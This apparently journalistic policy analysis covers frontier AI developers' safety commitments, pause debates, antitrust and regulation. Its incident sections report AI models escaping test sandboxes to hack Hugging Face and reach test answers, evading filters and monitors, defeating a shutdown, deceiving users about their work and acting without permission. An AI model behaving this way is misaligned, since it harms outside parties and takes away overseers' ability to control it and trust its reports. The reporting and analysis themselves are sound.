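Anthropic's original promise to pause, made in September 2023, had only a narrow exception. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions if AI could help defend against an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

In October 2024, the second version extended the clause from bad actors on the verge of causing a catastrophe to any other developer that posed a serious risk to the world and had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards because its model would add little to the danger. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the American government to regulate.

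This argument from marginal risk can be correct for every company and still lead to a bad result. Suppose one unprotected model creates a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophic attack, and each further one adds only 0.1 percentage points, because attackers need just one. With three such models on the market, the chance is 2.2 per cent. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would reduce the chance by only 0.1 percentage points, although the three models together create all of the risk.

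Anthropic removed the promise to pause on 24 February 2026. The company now commits unconditionally to keeping at least its existing safeguards for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, and to describing how it monitors models that could sabotage later systems. More demanding measures, such as security that stops leading state hackers from stealing model weights, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will produce a public roadmap of safety goals, which are not hard commitments, and Risk Reports every three to six months. The reports also cover models used only inside the company if those models pose significant extra risks. If a decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the report.

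Williams and Freund point out that the change also reversed the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic would begin with strong safeguards and might lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Both are versions of the conditional policy in the game, and they lead to the same outcome when each developer can see what the other is doing. When neither can see, two developers following the old policy would both hold back, while two following the new one would both proceed.

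### The reasons for the change

Anthropic gave three main reasons. Its test results were too uncertain to persuade others that the danger was real, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company acting alone could hardly meet the requirements for the most capable models. Anthropic could have defined those requirements loosely enough to meet easily, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. It also wanted to remove the incentive to deny that a model had reached a threshold.

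The political climate may already be changing. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

Karnofsky had been pressing for the change since February 2025. He thought that protecting weights from state hackers within about two years would require Anthropic to pause, perhaps for years, or accept restrictions with much the same effect. He did not think it should do either while others carried on. He also thought binding commitments were generally harder to get right than he had once believed, because a company that knows little about the future can commit itself to the wrong thing. He said such policies were meant to push companies to build safeguards and to give regulators something to copy, and that a voluntary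 pause had never been a central aim.

Anthropic's safeguards against misuse are some evidence for this view. The company built them partly because its policy required them, and it never had to pause. But the threat of a pause may have been part of why staff prioritized the work. Karnofsky thinks the main reason was that everyone knew the leadership had publicly adopted the goal. If he is right, the new roadmap should work nearly as well as the old promise, although he admits that this is an open question.

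Anthropic revised the policy three times in April and May 2026, and version 3.4 took effect in July. In version 3.1, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, which does not commit it to pausing. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports. None of the changes that Anthropic listed for the April and May revisions restored the promise.

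### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accepts in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that abandoning the promise openly was better than quietly breaking it later. He still thinks that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this makes the company's future commitments and agreements between developers harder to trust.

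Oliver Habryka, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, took a similar view. He thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it, so he did not want the company to pause merely because the policy required it. But he said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In 2023, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger has since said that he was explaining what the conditions were and had not claimed that Anthropic would never change them.

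In a narrow sense, Anthropic kept to its terms, because it had always reserved the right to revise the policy and the escape clause was public. But if the right to revise covers removing the central promise, outsiders could never have relied on that promise, and they have little reason to rely on the next one. Anthropic also benefited from the impression that its commitment was stronger, which helped it answer critics of its part in the race. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for that impression.

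Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), were critical of the change at first but became more favourable as they studied it. They compare three things Anthropic could have done if it could not build the required safeguards in time: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third, partly because using the clause would have given the company a reason to understate how much risk its model added. They had also never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

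Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. A company that admits in a report that the risk is too high, and then proceeds anyway, may attract much less scrutiny from the public, and perhaps from regulators, than one that breaks a promise to pause. They also fear that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. If Anthropic believes that competition prevents it from acting alone, they think it should campaign harder for regulation.

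### Escape clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has an escape clause too, but with more conditions. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework lets it lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has built or released a model that has a dangerous capability but lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

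The last condition is useful because, if every developer followed it, none could be the first to cut its safeguards. But one developer without such a rule could lower the standard for all the others, which would only have to keep their safeguards slightly stronger than that developer's.

Google DeepMind's clause is looser. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company said that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others followed. It did not specify what a rival would have to do first, or what Google DeepMind would have to tell the public. At both companies, as at Anthropic, the developer itself decides whether the conditions for using the exception have been met.

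### When a lone pause makes the world less safe

Anthropic believes that pausing alone would hurt its business, let less responsible developers take the lead, and leave it unable to do safety research or influence the industry. This is possible, but it depends on how far ahead the company is and how much more dangerous its rivals are.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe depends on which of two developers is ahead. If the careful one is ahead, the risk is 3 per cent, or 1 per cent if it has paused to build new safeguards. With a small lead, the careful developer has a 60 per cent chance of staying ahead if it carries on and a 10 per cent chance if it pauses. With a large lead, these chances are 90 and 50 per cent. The table gives the overall risk when the rival's model carries a risk of 5 or 3 per cent.

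| Careful developer | Rival's risk is 5% | Rival's risk is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Small lead, carries on | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Small lead, pauses | 4.6% | 2.8% |
| Large lead, carries on | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Large lead, pauses | 3.0% | 2.0% |

With these invented numbers, pausing alone increases the danger only if the lead is small and the rival is clearly more reckless, with a risk above 3.4 per cent.

The lead does seem small. In November 2026, Amodei wrote that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company with a three-month lead can pause for six weeks and stay ahead, but it could not pause for the years that Karnofsky thought the strictest security would take. Competitive pressure is therefore a much better argument against long pauses than short ones. Anthropic delayed its next model by at least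 six weeks that month without waiting for anyone else. It called such steps experiments and did not commit to them permanently, as Diario TI reports in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

It is harder to judge whether rivals are more reckless, because every developer can believe that it is the careful one. If several do, they will all carry on for the sake of safety. Staying in the race may also make rivals go faster. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence encourages others to pursue it too, and that a company can set a good example on safety from second place.

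People also disagree about the signal a pause would send. Karnofsky expected that a company that paused alone in the political climate of early 2026 would look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. He thought a company offering to slow down would be more convincing if it looked likely to win. Williams and Freund think a pause could have shown that Anthropic took the risk seriously and could have prompted others to act. A sacrifice is generally more believable than a statement, but it shows only what the company believes. If outsiders think the company is mistaken, the sacrifice will not change their minds, so a pause is most persuasive when the company can also publish strong evidence of danger.

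### Agreeing on a slower pace

If no developer wants to stop alone, the obvious remedy is for developers to slow down together. An open letter in July 2026 was titled "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei (2026) took up the phrase that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking developers to slow, but not stop, the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up.

He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He had changed his mind about slowing down because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, if just as badly aligned, could take over much of the internet. He argued that another year or two of research on current models could greatly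 reduce such risks.

His plan had three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and OpenAI promised to match it. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) observes that the first step binds the company that makes the promise, while the other two also bind its competitors.

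The evaluators could provide the verification that a conditional promise needs, but only if rivals trust them. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A competitor might reasonably want a check by an evaluator that Anthropic does not pay.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties. In the two-developer game, inspections alone are enough to sustain a joint pause if both developers want one and will respond when the other cheats. If a developer prefers to proceed, inspectors can only report that it has done so.

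### Antitrust law

An agreement to slow down could also be illegal. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and the clearest violations are agreements to raise prices or produce less. Courts condemn these *per se*, meaning without considering whether they had any benefits. Courts judge many other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

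*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that fear of antitrust action may deter even joint testing and the sharing of safety information. After Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) concluded that antitrust law might prevent one. An article in Lawfare suggests that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission could, without waiting for Congress, issue guidance placing good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

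Such guidance would help most with shared tests and warnings. An agreement to delay better products is closer to what antitrust law is meant to stop, because it harms customers and may benefit the companies. Even a public offer to hold back if rivals do the same might look to a regulator like an invitation to form a cartel.

Critics of Amodei's plan take this danger seriously. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", and The American Conservative argues that the rules would protect large companies from new competitors. The companies' interest in slower competition is a good reason not to let them set the pace of AI development in private, though it does not prove that the danger from AI is invented.

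A law that applies to every frontier developer largely avoids the problem, because the companies do not have to agree among themselves. Like the penalty in the game, it also covers developers that would never volunteer. Amodei called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective way to slow the pace, and in November he set out principles for such a law.

### China

American rules would not bind Chinese developers. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. This is the same argument made against one company pausing alone, applied to countries, and its strength also depends on the size of the lead.

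Amodei put the American lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Chinese progress continues at the same speed, American developers can delay by at most that much before they lose the lead, whether they stop or slow down. If they worked at half speed, for example, a nine-month lead would last 18 months and give them nine extra months. Amodei wants an additional year or two for safety research, which is longer than the lead he describes, so his plan needs China to slow down as well.

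One way to slow Chinese developers is to restrict their access to chips. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, partly because of American export controls, and Amodei wants to keep those controls while negotiating with Beijing. These aims may conflict, because China has less reason to accept a limit on the pace of AI development if it expects the limit to preserve an American lead. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude it from global governance.

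An agreement could still suit both countries if each feared an uncontrolled AI system more than it valued winning. Each would then do best by slowing down as long as the other did, as in the version of the game where the payoff for breaking away is only 2. But the countries would need to check each other's training runs, and neither is likely to welcome foreign inspectors in its most advanced data centres.

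## What developers did when their thresholds were reached

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic built models that reached, or might have reached, thresholds the companies had set for themselves. The companies also had accidents that their thresholds did not cover. The table lists the main steps they took.

| Date | Step | Promise that applied | Known cost | What set it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
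| May 2025 | Anthropic adds stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | Safeguards before release | No known delay | Threshold |
| July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as "High" for biology and chemistry | Safeguards before release | No known delay | Threshold |
| February 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" for cyber | Safeguards before release | Later access for some developers | Threshold |
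| July 2026 | OpenAI stops risky work in its research clusters | None specific to such tests | Delays to research | Incident |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses work on Astra, then limits access to it | Safeguards during development | Delays to Astra | Threshold, soon after an incident |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training and holds its largest run | Partly the same | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Both |
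| September 2026 | OpenAI stops training its most capable models | Monitoring rules from August | 11 days | Incident |
| September 2026 | OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | General safety standards | One release | Internal tests |
| November 2026 | Anthropic announces a training delay and a hold on general releases | No binding promise | At least six weeks | The company's own decision |

### Anthropic's stricter safeguards

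In 2023, Anthropic promised to apply stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, to any model that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. It first used them with Claude Opus 4. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company's modelling suggested a user might be able to make something like Covid-19 or a more dangerous flu. Anthropic kept its central promise by releasing the model with the safeguards in place, without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold.

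Anthropic did not keep a smaller promise it made in 2023, which was to define Level 4 by the time it reached Level 3, including the tests that would give early warning of it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy in force in May 2025 had general thresholds for Level 4 but not the detailed tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Its main list of revisions did not mention dropping the promise, but a marked-up copy linked from the same page did. Anthropic said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed Level 4 protection, but without the tests, outsiders had little to check that claim against.

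Anthropic also narrowed its security standard on 14 May, eight days before it released the model. The safeguards no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees who already had access to the systems that handle the model's weights. The new standard may have been more realistic, since insiders are very hard to stop, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Anthropic had weakened the standard at the last minute in order to meet it.

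### OpenAI's "High" ratings

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches its High capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also reduce the risk during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* added a report on how well the safeguards work, which the group reviews along with the report on what the model can do.

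In July 2025, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, as High for biology and chemistry. It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, and called the rating a precaution. In February 2026, it gave GPT-5.3-Codex a High cyber rating on the same basis and, according to Fortune, delayed full access for developers.

OpenAI had begun some of the preparation before the second rating. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reported in December 2025 that the company was already assuming in its plans that new models could be High. OpenAI was training them to handle harmful requests safely and setting up an advisory council of experienced security specialists. This is roughly how an if-then commitment is supposed to work, since the company prepared the safeguards first and then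 had little reason to delay the product.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious accident of 2026 happened in July, while OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model with their usual guardrails removed. The models got out of their isolated environment and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and data, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. The database included answers to the test. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the attack compromised accounts on four services and that a Senate investigation followed.

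A day before it announced the break-in, OpenAI disclosed that it had withdrawn another internal model over safety concerns. The company had told that model to keep its results on a benchmark private, but the model got onto the internet and posted them publicly.

The framework did not deal well with this danger. Its requirement to reduce risks during development did not yet apply, because OpenAI had not rated any model Critical. The break-in also happened during the kind of test that threshold policies depend on, in which testers must remove a model's guardrails so that its refusals don't hide what it can do. A developer that promises to test for dangerous abilities therefore also needs rules about where and how it runs the tests, and those rules must apply before anyone knows the result.

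OpenAI responded by halting any work by its frontier models in research clusters that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It later restored a more limited way to run code and reviewed each piece of work before letting it resume. It also began reviewing its models' earlier activity. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

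### Astra and the August pauses

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities and paused internal work on it until that work met stricter security controls, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports. The pause was close to what the framework required and came before Astra itself was known to have harmed anyone.

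OpenAI announced broader measures on 18 August. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and was still holding back its largest planned run while it checked its safeguards with smaller runs. It restarted the large run on 28 August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives both the break-in and the preliminary evidence about Astra as causes. OpenAI said the changes were not solely a response to the break-in, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

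The scope of the new rules gives some idea of whether the threshold or the break-in prompted each one. The strictest security controls applied to Astra and other cyber work, as one would expect if the threshold was the reason. But OpenAI also required closer monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all tests involving tools for any model at least as capable as Sol. This included models below the Critical threshold, which the framework would not have restricted during development but which the break-in had shown to be dangerous.

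OpenAI reported that these measures brought significant costs and delays to its research, and estimated that monitoring added 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitored. In mid-August much of the work on Astra was still waiting for more secure systems. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said researchers could not continue until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, which quotes her, the break-in had made the company realise its earlier safety assumptions were too weak.

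OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later. It limited the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, a research model in training found a gap in the filter that was supposed to keep it offline. It used the gap to contact an outside chatbot for help with a research question. A monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

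Since August, OpenAI had aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, so the monitoring worked as intended and the failure came at the next step. An if-then commitment can fail in the same way if a company detects the danger promptly but has no reliable way to stop the work.

OpenAI then paused the training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not resume training the model that had reached the internet, and planned a new run with changes to improve the model's alignment.

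During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research systems. Some moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. OpenAI fixed the problems before it resumed training. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

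In a pilot review earlier in 2026, two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations said in October that they had not verified this.

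The September pause lasted only eleven days, but it affected all of OpenAI's most capable models at the same time. OpenAI later wrote that the pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

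### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra. This was a different model from the one that had reached the internet. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. Jain said it also more often went ahead with a task without the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

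OpenAI held the model back because of the results of its tests for deception. It had not published a level of deception that would block a release, and no accident prompted the decision. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. That is plausible, because customers don't want a dishonest assistant. The case is therefore weak evidence that a developer will hold back a model that works well for its customers but endangers other people.

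It is hard to judge how much the cancellation set OpenAI back. OpenAI cancelled the release less than a month after its previous one, and it hoped to train later models from the same base. Mowshowitz thought the cancellation left Anthropic with a clear lead, and he suggested that Anthropic hold back its own most capable models until about the end of the year unless a rival caught up. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

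### Safety reviews before each stage

The stage-by-stage safety reviews that OpenAI described on 18 November come with new protections. In the research stage, the company cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet. It also has its strongest models repeatedly try to escape, so that staff can find weaknesses before other models do.

Once employees start using a model for work, it may have wider access to the internet and the company's code and internal messages, so isolation gives less protection. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese account of the document, the company then relies more on the model's alignment, limits built into the surrounding system and live monitoring. Staff watch particularly for attempts to get around security limits or send sensitive information outside the company.

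OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works on the systems that run the models, so it does not depend on each research project having its own shutdown. This addresses the failure of 20 September quite directly.

Monitoring works best when a model's written reasoning shows what it intends to do, including any plan to cheat, so OpenAI tests for this during training and before deployment. OpenAI acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases. But the Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversee the decisions, so the process still depends on people inside the organisation.

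### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Anthropic moved the early training of its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027. The news spread at the end of November, but the company's stock market filing of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to improve protection against the theft of its weights, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Anthropic warned investors that such delays could reduce revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

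Anthropic used the time for a large amount of security work. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These figures come from the company, and the number of issues does not show how serious they were.

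Scripps News reported that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models until its safety and security measures caught up, which Amodei said had led to "costly delays". Earlier in the year, it had similarly held back Mythos from February to June. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. The wait is meant to allow some time to study the model before it helps build its successor. Work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use. The company may extend the wait, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

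Accidents may have influenced the training delay, although Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The break-in at Hugging Face had helped change his mind about slowing down. Four of Anthropic's own models had also reached outside computer systems during tests, after a testing partner mistakenly left internet access on. One of them gained administrator access and then obtained an individual's personal data. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had deliberately tried to escape human oversight.

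No published threshold required the delay either, and in February Anthropic had removed its promise to pause. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how Anthropic would find this out. Under a promise of this kind, a company commits to a response, but outsiders cannot check whether the condition for it has been met.

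Outsiders also have trouble checking the delay itself. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough. The post still accepts that some delay happened, because a false statement in a stock market filing carries legal risk. Evaluators with permanent access to the company could confirm the dates, but Mowshowitz reports that AI companies have not given evaluators as much access as employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

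Investors gave little sign of regarding six weeks as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the day the delay made headlines, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own and that its business plan depends on using AI to improve AI. If that is right, Anthropic could manage a 14-day wait, but a much longer one would conflict with the plan investors bought into.

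### Studies of compliance

These cases involve two companies and mostly their best-known models. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments the companies had made to the American government from 2023 onwards. They applied their own detailed rubric to each company's public disclosures. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent.

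Companies scored lowest on securing their model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A company could protect its weights well and still score zero if it published nothing about it, and some secrecy about security is reasonable. The study is better evidence that outsiders cannot tell whether companies keep these promises than that companies break them.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, graded the promises in 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the whole process. Scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices found across all the frameworks would have scored 52 per cent.

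Few of the frameworks said which capabilities would make the company pause development, or put a number on the risk it would accept. OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps in 2026 that their frameworks did not require, so a low score does not show that a company behaves badly. But the missing details help explain why it is hard to say whether those steps kept a promise.

### Did accidents or commitments make the difference?

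A skeptic of commitments can point out that OpenAI's broadest pauses followed accidents. Before July 2026, reaching a threshold had led to extra safeguards but not to a long delay. Anthropic's six-week delay came after it had dropped its promise to pause, so the promise was not necessary for the delay.

Commitments are better judged by whether each model had the protection it needed at the time than by how many pauses they caused, because a developer whose safeguards are ready when a model reaches the threshold has no reason to pause. By that measure, the commitments did fairly well against misuse by customers, since OpenAI and Anthropic added safeguards before release in all four threshold cases. They did badly against accidents inside the company, where OpenAI had few requirements until a model reached Critical.

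There is also some evidence that frameworks made the later steps possible. By August 2026, OpenAI already had a definition of Critical, tests for cyber ability, a group to review the results and a rule that a Critical model needed safeguards during development. Without these, it would have had only days to come up with a reason to treat Astra differently from other models.

The frameworks provided much less of the actual protection. OpenAI introduced stricter isolation, wider monitoring and its 35-second shutdown after the break-in, and it decided to rewrite its framework, much of which dated from 2023. The break-in may also have affected the Astra rating. The evidence on 7 August was preliminary, and OpenAI may have been more willing to take ambiguous results seriously because its models had just attacked another business. The threshold was reached within a month of the break-in, so nobody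 can cleanly separate their effects.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, had expected early frameworks to be crude. He compared them to the first version of a software product, which a company releases, finds faults in and improves. He argued that fully developed methods could take decades, so critics should look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they leave open. OpenAI's changes after July fit this description well.

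The comparison to an early product is uncomfortable because people who try one usually choose to, whereas Hugging Face had not agreed to help OpenAI find the faults in its framework. The damage was limited enough for OpenAI to learn from it, so the break-in is as much an example of successful correction after harm as an argument for commitments.

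## The case for waiting for evidence

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in is roughly what opponents of early rules expect in most cases. Something goes wrong on a limited scale, and people find the cause and fix it. Many of these opponents accept that AI can do harm, but they think lawmakers know too little to write good rules yet and that bad rules would be hard to undo.

### Permission and precaution

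Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at an American think tank, calls his position "permissionless innovation". In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he describes it as freedom applied to technology, meaning that people can create new things without asking permission. He contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which he calls the "mother, may I" approach. According to the R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he thinks experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with specific abuses.

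The precautionary principle has a weak version and a strong one. Governments adopted a weak version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The strong version forbids an activity until someone shows that it is safe. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the strong version forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk. He still supported a narrower principle for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

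An if-then commitment mostly avoids Sunstein's objection, because it leaves developers free until a test shows a warning sign. It could also fit Thierer's exception, if a model that reaches a capability threshold counts as a concrete, near-term threat. How much evidence should trigger a response remains in dispute, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both added safeguards when they merely could not rule out a danger.

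### Whether early rules are guesses

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimating the probability of disaster from very advanced AI is "not meaningful", because there are no past data to check the estimates against. A rule based on such an estimate may protect against the wrong thing. This has already happened on a small scale with OpenAI's framework, which did little about accidents during testing.

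But people who wait for an incident still have to guess what it means. Eight days after OpenAI announced the break-in, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) argued that self-serving hype about it was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. In August, two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, citing the break-in (Mowshowitz, *AI #179 Part 2*). Their guess looks fairly good, since OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed the next month.

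Lawmakers can also choose rules that do little harm if the guess is wrong. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while a nutrition label requirement is process regulation. A lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but it is a reason to adopt process regulation, because labels, registers and risk reports provide the missing information.

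An if-then commitment combines a procedural rule, the duty to test, with a substantive one, the safeguard or delay that follows. Lack of evidence is therefore a good reason not to prescribe detailed safeguards years ahead, but a poor reason not to require tests.

### Lock-in and the advantage to large companies

Early rules can also outlast the methods they were written for. A law that requires a particular kind of filter may still require it after researchers find something better. In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, Thierer (2025) proposed that Congress prevent premature AI regulation with a moratorium, which would give lawmakers time to learn first. But lawmakers would also be committing to the moratorium in advance, with the same lack of knowledge. It would be safer with an exception for specified capabilities or incidents.

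Technology can become locked in even when no law requires it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concluded that early design and governance choices can shape a technology for a long time. Waiting therefore leaves the first lasting choices to developers. The best protection against lock-in is for rules to specify a result, such as safeguards that resist a skilled team of testers for a set time, and let developers choose the method.

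Rules may also protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer quotes the complaint that "paperwork favors the powerful". For example, if compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 20 per cent for one that earns $50 million. Some supporters of regulation also worry about large companies' influence. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks President Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

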